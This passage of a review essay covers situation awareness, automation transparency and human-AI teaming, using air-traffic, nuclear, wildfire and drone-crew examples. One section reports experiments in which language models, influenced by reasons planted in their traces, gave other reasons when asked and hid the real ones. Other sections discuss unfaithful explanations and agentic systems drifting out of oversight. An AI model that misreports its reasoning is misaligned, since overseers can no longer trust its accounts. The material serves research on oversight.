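| 1 | Current state, goals and proposed action | Take B south, at least 20 miles from the storm |
| 2 | Reasoning and constraints | The northern route is shorter but crosses military airspace, closed until 15:00 |
| 3 | Projection and uncertainty | B passes the storm in 20 minutes and arrives 4 minutes late, if the storm stays where it is |

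Each level could expose a different mistake. Level 1 shows whether the software is pursuing the right goal. At level 2, the controller might notice that the software's information is out of date, because she knows the military airspace has opened early. Level 3 shows that the software's projection keeps the storm in place. If the storm is drifting south at 30 knots, it will move 10 miles before B gets there, shrinking the 20-mile gap to 10. She couldn't discover this from the recommended route alone.

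In Endsley's theory, each level of awareness builds on the one below. Chen and colleagues don't claim this about levels of transparency. They suggest that someone in a hurry may need only levels 1 and 3, the proposed action and its expected result. The controller would have less to read, but she would have no chance to correct the mistake about the military airspace.

The model is less convincing in placing uncertainty at level 3, because the software's information about the present can be uncertain, as well as its projections. The National Academies describe a scheme by Endsley and a co-author that separates uncertainty about the data, their interpretation, the projection and the decision. For example, the weather picture might be ten minutes old, and the storm could have moved 5 miles since then. The controller couldn't tell from a single confidence figure for the detour whether to ask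 for a newer picture or question the forecast.

Chen and colleagues want transparency to help operators accept more of a system's right proposals and reject more of its wrong ones, not to increase trust in every case. Seeing more of an unreliable system should make people trust it less, so a study that reports only higher trust hasn't shown that a transparent display works.

### What the experiments found

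An experiment by Mercado and colleagues (2016) fits the model well. According to the National Academies, adding the agent's reasoning to its basic plan raised correct use of its proposals by 11 per cent and correct rejection of them by 12 per cent. Adding information about uncertainty raised correct use by 2 per cent and correct rejection by 14 per cent, so this information helped mainly when the agent was wrong.

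In *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency For Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*, Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2017) wrote that performance had improved consistently as agents became more transparent. Skraaning and colleagues looked at much the same research and did not find it compelling, because performance did not always rise from one transparency level to the next and the evidence on awareness was thin. They also found that designers had put the same kind of information at different levels in different experiments, so a result for "level 2" in one may reveal little about "level 2" in another.

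*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) is a broader systematic review of 17 experiments, about half of them on military tasks. Not every experiment measured every outcome.

| Outcome with more transparency | Better | No change | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situation awareness | 5 studies, some only in part | 4 | 0 |
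| Workload | 4 | The others that reported it | 2 |
| Accuracy in judging proposals and other decisions | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Time to respond to proposals | 2 | 1 | 1 |

These counts are encouraging, particularly because greater awareness didn't usually come with more workload. But they don't show how large the gains were, some of the samples were small, and twelve of the studies used people who weren't experts in the task. In one experiment, SAGAT scores rose with transparency while SART ratings did not, which supports the suspicion that SART measures something closer to confidence.

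The results also depended on the task. Transparency helped most reliably when people judged proposals or supervised automation and stepped in when necessary. The evidence that it helped was weaker when people only monitored. Understanding an agent better does not necessarily improve someone's understanding of the surroundings. In one monitoring study, people watched a robotic squad member while looking for threats around it, and more information about the robot did little to help them find the threats.

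### Components and procedures in a nuclear plant

*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments with licensed crews in a full-scope nuclear simulator. They are particularly important because few of the studies in this area involved professionals. The experiments varied how much of the automation operators could see, whereas Skraaning and Jamieson's study of procedure automation and awareness varied how much the automation did.

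The first two experiments dealt with the automation of individual parts of the plant, such as controllers and the interlocks that block unsafe actions. The researchers displayed automatic activity next to the components it affected, added screens for following controllers and programs in detail, and gave operators spoken messages. According to van de Merwe and colleagues, operators responded faster to problems, detected more deviations, achieved more of their goals and found the work less demanding. Self-rated awareness improved only in the second experiment, when the spoken messages included why equipment had failed as well as what had failed.

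In the third experiment, automation carried out the procedures for starting the plant from cold while operators monitored it and intervened when it was interrupted. Separate screens showed its current step, its past and planned actions, and any alerts. Awareness, workload and goal achievement did not improve with these screens, and operators who had them detected fewer deviations in the plant and made fewer checks.

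Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the operators struggled to watch the plant and the automation at once, and that the separate screens drew their attention away from the plant. The drop in checking fits this explanation. When a display marks an interlock beside the valve that the interlock is holding shut, an operator can see what the automation is doing and how it affects the plant in one look. When a separate screen shows that the automation has reached step 14, the operator still has to find out what that step has done to the plant.

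The kind of automation could also be the reason. The operators in the third experiment had handed over much of running the plant, so they may have been less engaged regardless of what the screens showed. The experiments can't separate these explanations because the automation, the location of the information and the operators' role all changed together. The researchers also measured awareness differently, using SART in the first two experiments and a test of the operators' overview of the plant in the third.

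Researchers could test whether the separate screens were the problem by keeping the procedure automation and displaying each step beside the equipment it is changing. If the benefit returned, designers could attribute its earlier absence to the screens. Until someone runs that experiment, Skraaning and Jamieson are right to advise caution about extending their good results to automation that takes over whole procedures.

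### The cost of reading

Every extra piece of information takes time to read. At 240 words a minute, a 90-word explanation takes about 22 seconds, more than half the time the Tupolev's crew had to respond to TCAS over Überlingen. Graphics can be quicker to read than text, but they can clutter a screen. Chen and colleagues cite an air traffic study in which colours and symbols showing uncertainty helped people, but adding the projected path did not make them significantly more accurate.

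People may also read an explanation instead of checking the advice. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) tracked the eyes of people judging changes to a nursing rota. With explanations, participants spent more time looking at the explanation and less at the rota. They generally liked the explanations, but did not accept significantly more or less of the advice or feel more confident in their decisions. A controller who did the same would know more about the software's argument but would have looked less at the traffic.

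The problem gets worse when there are many explanations. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) considers a submarine technician who monitors a network of nearly a thousand devices while helping to run the combat systems. AI software investigates suspicious events and writes a reasoning trace, a step-by-step justification, for each one. The paper cites a figure of 4,484 alerts a day for security teams on land. If each alert came with a trace that took one minute to read, reading a day's traces would take about 75 hours.

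The proposed solution is software that decides which traces the technician sees, based on the risk of each event and an estimate of how busy she is. The estimate would come from data the submarine already records, such as its depth and the number of nearby vessels. In a quiet period she might audit a whole trace, but in a busy one she would see only the riskiest step of the most serious cases.

This proposal has no experimental results, and Conklin and colleagues describe their central claim, that such data can predict when people review traces less well, as a hypothesis. The design also depends on the software recognising risk correctly. If the software wrongly classes an intrusion as harmless, the trace may never reach the technician, the one person who could notice the mistake. Conklin and colleagues would keep the hidden traces for later audit and make the technician review a sample of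 them, but an audit could come too late to stop the intrusion.

### Explanations that persuade

A fluent explanation can make wrong advice more convincing and so encourage automation bias. The National Academies cite research in which people relied too much on automation after they were given explanations that contained no new information.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested several kinds of explanation from language models. Five groups of 25 high-school graduates saw problems from a difficult engineering entrance exam, along with a model's answers. Each person judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned a bonus for judging correctly. Most participants couldn't solve the problems themselves, so they had to depend on the explanation. The last column is calculated from the accuracy rates in the paper.

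| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| The model's reasoning trace | 76% | 55% |
| A summary of the trace | 65% | 52% |
| Arguments for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided arguments are "persuasive but not informative", but their figures support this only weakly. Traces raised acceptance of wrong answers by 2 percentage points and one-sided arguments by 5. Each figure is based on about 100 judgments, so these differences could easily be due to chance. Acceptance of right answers rose by about 15 points. The researchers define false trust as the share of accepted answers that are wrong, and by that measure people who saw no explanation did worst, at 47 per cent.

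Showing people arguments both for and against an answer gave the lowest rate of false trust, 41 per cent. This is promising because it gives them a reason to hesitate as well as a reason to agree. But the difference between accepting 53 and 47 per cent of wrong answers could be due to chance, and two arguments take longer to read than one.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a similar pattern. With explanations, people followed right advice 74.6 per cent of the time, up from 69.9 per cent. They corrected wrong advice 37.7 per cent of the time, down from 40.0 per cent, a drop that was not statistically significant. If we take both changes at face value and write r for the proportion of advice that is right, the change in correct decisions per 100 is:

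4.7r − 2.3(1 − r)

This is positive when r is above 0.33, so the explanations would improve decisions overall if more than about a third of the advice were right. But following wrong advice may do far more harm than ignoring right advice. If it does ten times as much harm, the 2.3 becomes 23, and at least 83 per cent of the advice has to be right for the explanations to help overall. An explanation that helps people plan a rota could therefore be dangerous in a cockpit, even if it changes people's behaviour by the same amount.

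Explanations do less harm when people have a way to test them. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a large experiment by Kim and others in which explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, while cited sources and visible inconsistencies in the explanations were associated with less reliance on wrong ones. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) cites experiments on diagnosing skin conditions in which explanations increased automation bias among lay people, but experienced doctors resisted wrong advice better.

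### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

An explanation is faithful if it describes what produced the output. A language model can write a plausible reason for almost any answer, so plausibility is poor evidence of faithfulness.

In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) planted reasons in the reasoning traces of three models, using 50 questions on different subjects. For example, they asked for the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, a list on which Einstein almost always appears. They then inserted a sentence into the trace, written as though by the model, that gave either a hostile reason to leave him out (the model hates humans) or a mild one (pseudo-scientific groups have misused his name). Afterwards they asked the model why Einstein was missing.

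| Model | Usual item listed, no planted reason | With hostile reason | With mild reason | Hostile reason admitted | Mild reason admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% | 26.4% | 43.6% | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 8.1% | 7.1% | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 7.8% | 13.9% | 1.0% | 14.2% |

Reasons planted in the traces clearly changed the models' answers. But when asked to explain those answers, the models usually gave a different reason, such as that Einstein overshadows other scientists. Hao and colleagues call this concealment, though a model could also give a wrong explanation without anything like an intention to hide the right one.

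The rates of admission may also be too low, because the researchers seem to have asked the question after every planted reason, even when the model had listed Einstein anyway and had nothing to admit. This would matter most for DeepSeek-R1, which the planted reasons influenced least often. Even so, an operator who asks a model "why?" afterward can't assume that the answer describes what happened.

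The trace would have revealed the planted reason, but operators often can't read it. Palod and colleagues note that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic appear to show users summaries of their models' traces. A full trace can also mislead, because its reasoning may be invalid even when the answer is right. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) used school-level maths problems with reasoning that a program could check, and 31.6 per cent of the right answers to the hardest problems came with invalid reasoning. The experiment did not test faithfulness, since a model might compute an answer soundly and write out bad reasons for it.

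An explanation is unfaithful if it misrepresents how the system reached its recommendation. How much this matters depends on what the operator uses the explanation for. Suppose a language model recommends turning aircraft B behind aircraft A "because A will cross first". The controller can check on her screen whether A will cross first, so the explanation can improve her situation awareness even if the model's recommendation had a different basis.

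But it can damage her mental model of the software. Suppose the software recommends taking B south of the storm and gives the closed military airspace as its reason, but actually tends to choose whichever route comes first in its input. She will expect it to recommend the northern route once the airspace opens. If it recommends the southern route again, she may conclude that the airspace has closed again and send B the long way round a storm that is drifting towards it.

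## How humans and AI systems share an understanding of the situation

A display can show a controller what her software is doing, but it gives the software no information about her. This is a problem when a person and an AI system each have information the other needs.

In a hypothetical wildfire, an AI system tracks the fire front from satellite images and wind readings, while an incident commander tracks the crews by radio. Crew 3 is working in a valley with one road out and needs 40 minutes to drive clear. The system forecasts that the fire will reach the road at 16:00, so the crew has to leave by 15:20. The commander plans to call them out at 15:10.

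At 14:30 the wind turns. The system now forecasts that the fire will reach the road at 15:20, so crew 3 has to leave by 14:40. The new forecast appears on a map that the commander isn't looking at, and the system has no record of the crew. Together, the commander and the system have the information needed to see that the crew has ten minutes to leave. Whether this team is aware of the danger depends on what we think a team shares.

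### Four accounts of a team's awareness

Team members share a mental model when their knowledge of the task and of one another is similar or compatible enough for them to anticipate each other. *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* (2022), a review, traces the idea to research on team training published in 1993. Lindley, Burlin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams* that members can know different things and even disagree, as long as they understand those differences well enough to coordinate.

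The commander needs to know that the software revises forecasts without alerting her, but not how it processes wind readings. The software needs information about the crews that depend on the road. Without this information, neither can predict what the other will do or need, which is why the revised forecast isn't passed on. But even a team with excellent mental models can have an outdated picture of the fire.

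Endsley defines team situation awareness, which concerns the current picture, as the degree to which each member has "the SA required for his or her responsibilities". The National Academies point out that it is therefore not enough for one member to have information if the member who needs it doesn't. The commander needs to know when the road will close and has the wrong time, so the team lacks situation awareness at 14:31. Endsley also uses a narrower term, shared situation awareness, for members having the same picture of what several of them need to know for their jobs. Here that includes the road, but not every wind reading.

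Neville Stanton, a British human factors researcher, and his colleagues instead treat awareness as distributed across a system of people and equipment. It includes both the forecast in the software and the commander's memory of where the crew is. These parts don't have to match, but each person has to get the information they need in time. At 14:31 the system contains the information but has failed to deliver it.

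Nancy Cooke and her colleagues go further in treating awareness as a property of the team rather than of individuals. In their theory of interactive team cognition, communication and coordination are the team's thinking, not just signs of it. *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players* (Cooke, Demir and McNeese, 2016) describes measuring team awareness by whether the necessary members notice a change and correct for it in time. Nobody has yet said or done anything about the wind, so by this measure the team is not aware of it either.

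All four accounts therefore imply that something is wrong at 14:31, but their conclusions differ if the software can also act. Suppose it has the crew's position and radios them to leave, and they get out safely, but nobody tells the commander.

| Account | What researchers would examine | Is the team aware? |
|---|---|---|
| Shared mental models | Whether commander and software can anticipate each other | Unclear, but she did not anticipate the software's order |
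| Team situation awareness | Whether each member knows what the role requires | No, because she is responsible for a crew whose position she doesn't know |
| Distributed awareness | Whether information reaches the part of the system that needs it | Yes, as far as the withdrawal is concerned |
| Interactive team cognition | Whether members communicate and adjust in time | Yes, as far as the withdrawal is concerned |

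At 14:50, the commander sends a water tanker up the valley to supply a crew that is no longer there. A researcher using Endsley's account could identify this risk before the tanker leaves. Researchers using the other two accounts could also criticise the missing message to the commander, but they would have to look beyond the successful withdrawal. One difficulty with Endsley's account is that someone must first decide what each role needs to know. For example, the commander might need only a list of closed roads if the software had authority over withdrawals.

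Cooke's measure also risks the circularity that critics found in research on individuals, because it counts dealing with a problem as being aware of it. Measuring agreement between team members avoids this but can miss a shared mistake. If a broken wind sensor leads both the software and the commander to wrongly predict that the fire will arrive at 16:00, their predictions match, but the crew is still in danger.

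### What each side has to track

The commander has to track the task, the AI system and the teamwork. The task includes the fire, the crews and the remaining jobs. For the AI system, she needs to know which data it is using, how reliable it is in these conditions and what it will do next. For the teamwork, she needs to know who is watching the road, who will warn whom and who decides. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review, divides this knowledge into four parts, two of which cover the equipment and what each team member is good at.

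If people and software swap tasks during the work, people have to keep checking who is doing what. The National Academies therefore include the division of labour in situation awareness as well as in the mental model. Suppose the software tracks crew vehicles by GPS, but the job returns to the commander when the signal fails in the valley. If she doesn't notice the change, nobody is tracking crew 3, even though she knows how the system is supposed to work.

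The software also needs a record of the commander's situation. To judge whether a new forecast is urgent, it needs to know that crew 3 depends on the road, how long the drive takes and when she plans to call them out. It should warn her if:

planned departure is later than (forecast arrival of the fire − driving time)

Under the first forecast, the planned 15:10 departure is before the 15:20 deadline, so she needs no warning. Under the second, that departure is half an hour after the 14:40 deadline, so she needs a warning immediately. If she had planned to withdraw the crew at 14:35, the second forecast would be much less urgent. The software therefore needs her plan to determine how important a forecast is.

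It would also help to record which forecast she last confirmed and how busy she is. The National Academies add that an AI system may need a model of its own performance and limits to alert people when they need to step in. They call this self-awareness but say they don't mean consciousness. For example, a fire model that performs badly in steep valleys could attach a wider margin to its forecast for crew 3.

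The National Academies still considered it an open question whether software works better when it tracks its operator's state. Estimating workload could easily do harm if the software held back the 14:40 warning because the commander seemed busy. Tracking her plan is a safer place to start, since she can state it and correct it. Lindley and colleagues note that research on explanation often helps the person learn about the AI while the AI maintains no model of the person.

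### Whether a machine can have situation awareness

In a practical sense, the fire software can have all three levels of awareness. It detects heat, identifies a fire front moving towards the road and projects when the front will arrive. Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming*, propose a similar working definition, which covers the information an AI system has encoded about the task and the person, its internal model of the task and of what the person wants, and its projections. Lindley and colleagues similarly use "understands" to refer to an agent's representations and actions, not to humanlike comprehension.

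The software in this example forecasts that a road will close at 15:20, but it has no record of crew 3, so it can't connect the forecast to anyone's safety. A sceptic could therefore say, with some truth, that the software has only data and that the closure means nothing to it. Designers can add the crew's position and travel time to make that connection possible, without settling whether machines have experiences.

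They can then test whether the software uses the information, for example by moving crew 3 to the safe side of the road in a simulation and checking whether the warning disappears. If the warning remains, the software is responding to the closing road without taking account of who needs it. This kind of test is more reliable than asking a language model what it has understood, since a model's account of its own reasoning can be false. Lou and colleagues suggest examining what a system attends to and how it represents the task, but they acknowledge that researchers still have to translate these internal states into a form people can compare with their own understanding.

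The answer affects how researchers measure a team. If they count the software's representations as awareness, they can freeze a simulation and compare those representations with the commander's understanding, question by question. If they look only at the commander's answers, they may miss that the software had the correct closing time but did not pass it on.

Treating software as "aware" doesn't change who is responsible. *Unraveling Human–AI Teaming* (Lou, Lu and colleagues, 2025) points out that an AI system can't be fully responsible for its decisions. A correct forecast inside the software therefore doesn't relieve anyone of the duty to warn the crew. If an organisation assumes that the software's "awareness" covers this duty, it may leave nobody assigned to give the warning.

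### Drone crews with a synthetic pilot

The best-known experiments on AI team members come from Cooke's laboratory in Arizona. Crews of three flew a simulated drone and photographed as many targets as possible in 40-minute missions. The navigator supplied the route and the restrictions at each target, the pilot controlled height and speed, and the photographer ran the camera. To get a good photograph, the navigator first had to tell the pilot about the target, the pilot and photographer then had to agree on height and speed, and the photographer had to report whether the picture was good.

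An early experiment with 20 all-human crews is relevant to the dispute over what teams share. The researchers asked each person how closely related terms such as altitude and shutter speed were, then measured how similar the answers were within each crew. Performance and coordination improved over five missions, but similarity did not change significantly. This fits Cooke's view that interaction matters more than shared knowledge. However, the test covered only a few terms, and the researchers accidentally left one out and used another twice. Crews could have learned a great deal about one another that the test didn't measure.

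The main experiment compared three kinds of pilot, with ten crews for each. The first was a computer program that the US Air Force Research Laboratory had built on ACT-R, a general model of human memory and skill. The second was a person new to the task. The third was an experimenter who knew the task well and followed a script for asking for and supplying information at the right time. The navigators and photographers were always new to the task.

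McNeese, Demir and colleagues (2018), in *Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate*, published the results in a journal. The 2016 report by Cooke and colleagues gives more of the figures:

| Average | Synthetic pilot | Novice pilot | Expert pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crew's mission score, out of 1,000 | 293 | 249 | 398 |
| Pilot's own score, out of 1,000 | 608 | 765 | 854 |
| Efficiency at targets, out of 1,000 | 820 | 866 | 939 |
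| Rating of teamwork, from 1 to 5 | 2.2 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| Updates on own status | 14.9 | 19.3 | 25.5 |
| Questions about others' status, first mission | 5.5 | 14.2 | 17.9 |
| Questions about others' status, last mission | 5.8 | 7.4 | 12.7 |

McNeese and colleagues conclude that crews with the synthetic pilot performed as well overall as crews of novices, though less efficiently at each target. The difference in mission scores was not statistically significant, but with only ten crews per group this doesn't show that they were equally good. In four missions, the synthetic pilot stopped interacting with its crew because of technical problems, and the researchers replaced those scores with statistical estimates. This is reasonable for studying a working teammate, but it probably makes the system's performance look better than it was.

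The synthetic pilot scored 889 in 120 test runs with simple simulated partners, well above the report's average of 767 for human pilots. With real people, its score fell to 608. A designer who tested it only with other software would have badly overestimated how well it performs with people.

Researchers call it "pushing" when people offer information unasked and "pulling" when they request it. The crews with synthetic pilots gave 14.9 status updates and asked fewer than 6 questions, fewer of both than the other crews. These counts seem to conflict with Cooke and colleagues' description of these crews as pulling more than they pushed. Notably, the synthetic-pilot crews' questions did not decline with experience, whereas questions in the human crews fell by between 29 and 48 per cent, perhaps because people learned to supply what others were about to ask for.

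The synthetic pilot's limited language may explain part of this. Participants had to write to it using a template because it couldn't handle all ordinary messages, and that alone could have discouraged them from volunteering information. The expert's script also called for well-timed exchanges, so the high counts in those crews may partly result from the experiment's design. Even so, two novices scored about 150 points higher with the expert as their pilot than with a novice pilot, and only the crews with the expert improved over the missions.

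The researchers also introduced "roadblocks", such as a new target in the middle of a mission. The odds of overcoming one were about 4.2 times as high with an expert pilot as with a novice, and about seven times as high as with the synthetic pilot. For example, if crews with an expert pilot overcame 80 per cent of roadblocks, crews with a novice would overcome about 49 per cent and crews with the synthetic pilot about 37 per cent. The difference between the novice and synthetic pilots was not statistically significant.

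In a later version of the drone task, a person imitated an AI pilot and made planned mistakes, such as moving on before the photographer had taken the picture. When this happened, the best crews offered more information but also asked more questions. Pulling information is therefore not in itself a sign of bad teamwork. Crews can work without many questions when everyone is acting as expected, but they need to ask questions to find out why a teammate is not.

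### Language models and shared understanding

A language model would not need the drone crews' message template, but keeping track of a team takes more than understanding ordinary sentences. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz (2025), in *LLMs and their Limited Theory of Mind*, had language models read six recorded team dialogues, write out what the team members believed, and then compare those beliefs to find mismatches. The models produced coherent accounts in simple cases but made systematic errors with spatial reasoning and with the hesitations and false starts of transcribed speech. Spatial descriptions and false starts are both common on a fire radio, where a crew might say it is "on the north, no, the other side of the ridge".

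*Are you with me?* (2026) reports a similar use of a language model to detect mismatches. It compares two teams that had received the same briefings. In the team where the model found more mismatches, members weren't sure whether they were looking at the same water tower. That team scored 5 out of 19 for identifying targets, and the other scored 8. Two teams are too few to support the paper's claim that the model's assessments correlate strongly with performance, because any two teams that differ on both measures will show a perfect correlation, positive or negative. The confusion about the water tower is better evidence because it is a specific mismatch that could have caused an error.

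In both papers the language model observes a team. *LLM-Mediated Human-AI Interaction in Search and Rescue* (2026) describes an experiment in which the model also guided people through a simulated rescue. With its help, people rescued more victims per step but not more in total. They probably took fewer steps, perhaps because they spent time reading. They also looked more at the chat window and less at the surroundings. Experts seemed to keep checking the environment while using the guidance, whereas novices relied more heavily on the guidance.

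These results suggest that talking to an AI teammate might reduce people's awareness of the task. But the experiment recorded where people looked and did not compare their understanding of the situation with the model's. To measure shared understanding, researchers would have to pause the rescue and ask both the participant and the model where the remaining victims are, which routes are blocked and what the other is about to do. They could then check both sets of answers against the simulation.

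Conversation itself may also lead to misunderstandings. People establish common ground by acknowledging what others say and asking about anything unclear. Lindley and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Shaikh and others that language models do this less than people in dialogue, and seem to respond as if common ground already exists. Fluent replies can therefore lead the commander to think that she and the software are referring to the same road when neither has checked.

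### How a team keeps a common picture

When the fire forecast changes, the software should display what has changed and what follows from it, for example "Road closes at 15:20, not 16:00. Crew 3 must leave by 14:40." Including the old time shows the commander which belief to replace. The software should not announce every change, because a system that recalculates once a minute could send 60 messages an hour. It can use the comparison with her planned departure to pick out the changes that affect her decisions. Messages also need to arrive early enough to be useful. The Boeing's crew over Überlingen reported their descent only seconds before the collision.

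The commander then has to confirm receipt. Replying "crew 3 out by 14:40" is better than pressing "OK" because it lets the software check that she has the right crew and time. Silence is hard to interpret, especially in text. In one of the drone laboratory's experiments, people took an average of 10.5 seconds to open a message. In another, people largely failed to notice when researchers deliberately broke communication links, because people using text chat don't expect an immediate answer. With ten minutes to spare, the fire software should treat a minute's silence as a failed delivery and try another channel.

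The commander should also offer information before the software needs it. If she sends crew 3 to a different valley and doesn't enter the move, the software will keep protecting the wrong road. But every update takes time away from her other work. The facts most worth entering are those that only she has and that would change what the software does, such as a new crew position or a change of plan. A good interface could take these from the orders she already sends by text, so she doesn't have to enter them twice.

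Sometimes the commander and the software disagree. Suppose that at 14:00, before the wind turns, a lookout reports flames on the ridge and the commander concludes that the road will close at 15:30. The software still forecasts 16:00. Comparing the evidence behind the two times might show which is right, for instance if the software's latest satellite image is 20 minutes old. If the commander can't resolve the disagreement before 14:50, the crew should leave then, because leaving half an hour too late could kill them, and that risk outweighs the work on the fire they would lose by leaving half an hour too early.

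Lou and colleagues (2025) warn that AI systems can be overly accommodating and create false confidence. If the software adopts the commander's estimate when she objects, the screen no longer shows the disagreement, but nobody has learned where the fire is. The software should keep showing its own forecast and the reason it differs from hers, even after she has overruled it.

Handing over to a new shift is harder still, because instructions can stay in the log after the reasons for them have gone. Lindley and colleagues describe a cycle in which team members build a shared understanding, act on it, diverge in how they see the situation and have to rebuild it. For example, the log may still contain the instruction "keep the valley road open" after crew 3 has left. The incoming commander, or the software, could then keep directing water drops at a road that nobody needs. In a good handover,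 the outgoing commander explains which entries still apply, why they matter and who is now responsible for each. The incoming commander should then state the plan in her own words, so that the outgoing one can correct it.

An AI system given more of the record won't necessarily use it well. Lindley and colleagues cite work by Gloaguen and others in which files of background information made AI agents more expensive to run and did not generally make them more successful. Lindley and colleagues base their own framework on two studies of research teams and their experience with a shared workspace. They have not tested it prospectively, and none of these teams had to evacuate people within minutes.

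### When the software makes its own plans

The fire system described so far has one fixed job. Agentic AI systems can pursue a goal through many steps, choosing and revising them as they go. If a commander asked one to protect both the crews and a nearby village, it might start redirecting water-dropping aircraft without further instructions.

Lou and colleagues have published two theoretical papers on what this does to team situation awareness, neither of which tests its ideas on a team. In the 2025 paper, they place human and AI awareness side by side and argue that teams need both clear roles and the flexibility to change them. That flexibility makes roles harder to keep clear, because every change gives the members something new to track.

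The 2026 paper expresses more doubt that shared awareness is enough. It identifies three things that can be uncertain about an agentic system: what it will do next, whether its outputs are well founded, and whether its goals and limits will stay the same between uses. A software update, access to a new tool or a growing memory of past conversations could change the system's goals and limits without the commander noticing.

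Lou and colleagues use the term "projection congruence" for the degree to which a person and an AI system expect similar futures and give similar weight to competing goals. The commander and the software might both expect the fire to reach the valley road at 15:20 and the village at 17:00, yet disagree about which to protect first. The term usefully draws attention to this kind of disagreement, but it combines a forecast with a value judgement. Better data can correct a forecast, whereas only someone with the authority can decide whether to protect the road or the village first. Researchers should therefore measure the two separately.

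They also describe "oversight decoupling", in which a person knows the state of the task but has lost track of how the system decides what to do. Every report the commander receives could be accurate while the software gradually abandons the eastern side of the fire. She would do well on questions about the front's current position and still be surprised by the software's next move. Lou and colleagues propose checkpoints where a person must reapprove the plan, such as before the system goes beyond its original task, commits resources irreversibly or hands work to another system. This is sensible, although a commander who has lost track of the plan could approve it without understanding it.

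Repeated interaction may cause a person's and an AI system's understanding of the situation to diverge, although team theories usually assume that members correct one another over time. An agentic system may build on an early misunderstanding, and because each later step looks reasonable, the person has no obvious reason to object. The system then treats her replies as further evidence for its mistaken model of what she wants.

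This could happen, but we can't assume it is typical. The drone crews with a synthetic pilot got worse over five missions, but this doesn't test the theory, because the pilot did not set its own goals and the crews had to work around its limited language. To test the theory properly, researchers would need to question people and an agentic system repeatedly during a long task, and compare the results with those from a system whose goals and plans stay fixed. If the theory is right, the expectations of people and the system should diverge more when the system is agentic, even if people have regular chances to correct it.

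### Whether "teammate" is the right word

The National Academies describe a shift from AI as "simply a tool" to AI as a teammate. They expect an AI teammate to collaborate actively, anticipate people's needs, provide back-up and report its progress. In *Key Criteria and Challenges for Human-AI/Autonomy Teaming*, McNeese's criteria for a human-AI team are that at least two members work interdependently towards a common goal and that the AI has its own role and a significant degree of agency. He counts 76 empirical studies that meet these criteria.

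By these criteria, firefighting software that plans water drops could be a teammate, but a map that only shows the fire front probably could not. The criteria are useful for choosing which studies to compare. They don't require the AI to care about the outcome, answer for its mistakes or notice that a colleague is in trouble, all of which people usually expect of a teammate.

Critics think the word encourages these expectations. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman has argued that designers should aim for powerful tools that people control, because describing machines as partners blurs who is responsible. Supporters of the term can answer that "tool" leads people to expect too little. A designer who thinks of the fire system as a tool may never ask whether it should interrupt the commander with a warning.

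In one of the drone experiments, all 20 crews had a human pilot, but the researchers told half of the navigators and photographers that the pilot was synthetic. Those who believed this rated the pilot more highly as a team member and were keener to work with the same pilot again. Their crews also made more suggestions, 696 compared with 511, which the researchers interpreted as a need for control, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Mission scores were almost identical. When asked later, 90 per cent of those told that the pilot was synthetic said they had suspected a human at some point, although the question may have prompted the answer.

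The results suggest that people can think more highly of an AI teammate without working any better with it, which is a reason for caution about using the word "teammate" in training or marketing. A commander who hears it may assume that the software will warn her if crew 3 is in danger, although its designers never gave it the crew's position. She would be safer with a list of what the software will do: which changes it announces, how it checks that she has received them, which facts she has to give it, and when it will act without her approval.

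## Keeping operators able to take over

A commander who knows exactly what her software will do may still be unable to do its job when it stops working. Designers and trainers can protect that ability in several ways, each of which addresses a different way operators lose it. Nearly all of these methods sacrifice some of the time savings or accuracy that made the software useful.

| Remedy | Loss it addresses | Cost in routine work |
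|---|---|---|
| Leaving the choice of action to the operator | Understanding that fades when people only watch | Slower work |
| Training with failures and wrong advice | Checking, and knowledge of the tool's limits | Training time and more checking |
| Asking for the operator's judgement first | Her own search for evidence | Time on every case |
| Scheduled manual work | Skill and mental models | The tool's benefit during those hours |
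| Shifting tasks with workload or operator state | Attention, when she has too much or too little to do | More changes to keep track of |
| Handing over in stages | The current picture of the situation | Earlier warnings, some of them unnecessary |

### Leaving the choice to the operator

An operator must understand the situation before choosing an action. *Preliminary Framework for Human-Automation Collaboration* (Oxstrand, Le Blanc and Spielman, 2015) describes two experiments in which people with no nuclear experience ran a simplified process plant. At the intermediate level of automation, the software monitored the plant and proposed actions, the participant chose one, and the software carried it out.

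In the second experiment, more automation improved performance in normal operation but lowered awareness and made faults harder to handle. People using the intermediate level of automation handled faults well but did worse in normal operation than people who could hand whole tasks to the software. The report gives the direction of these effects but not their size, so a designer can't use it to judge whether the trade-off is worthwhile.

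A weaker version of this remedy is to ask the operator only to approve each action. In *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6*, Watkins, Grasso and colleagues compared software that waits for approval with software that acts unless the operator stops it, using a simulated nuclear emergency. People responded faster in some tasks when the software didn't wait, but they also felt more time pressure. Requiring approval may therefore slow operators somewhat without adding to their workload.

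It may not do much to keep operators thinking for themselves either. In a later experiment, participants accepted about 94 per cent of the software's recommendations on simple checking tasks. Accepting them is sensible when the software is usually right, but the acceptance rate doesn't show whether participants had worked out the answers themselves.

### Training with failures and wrong advice

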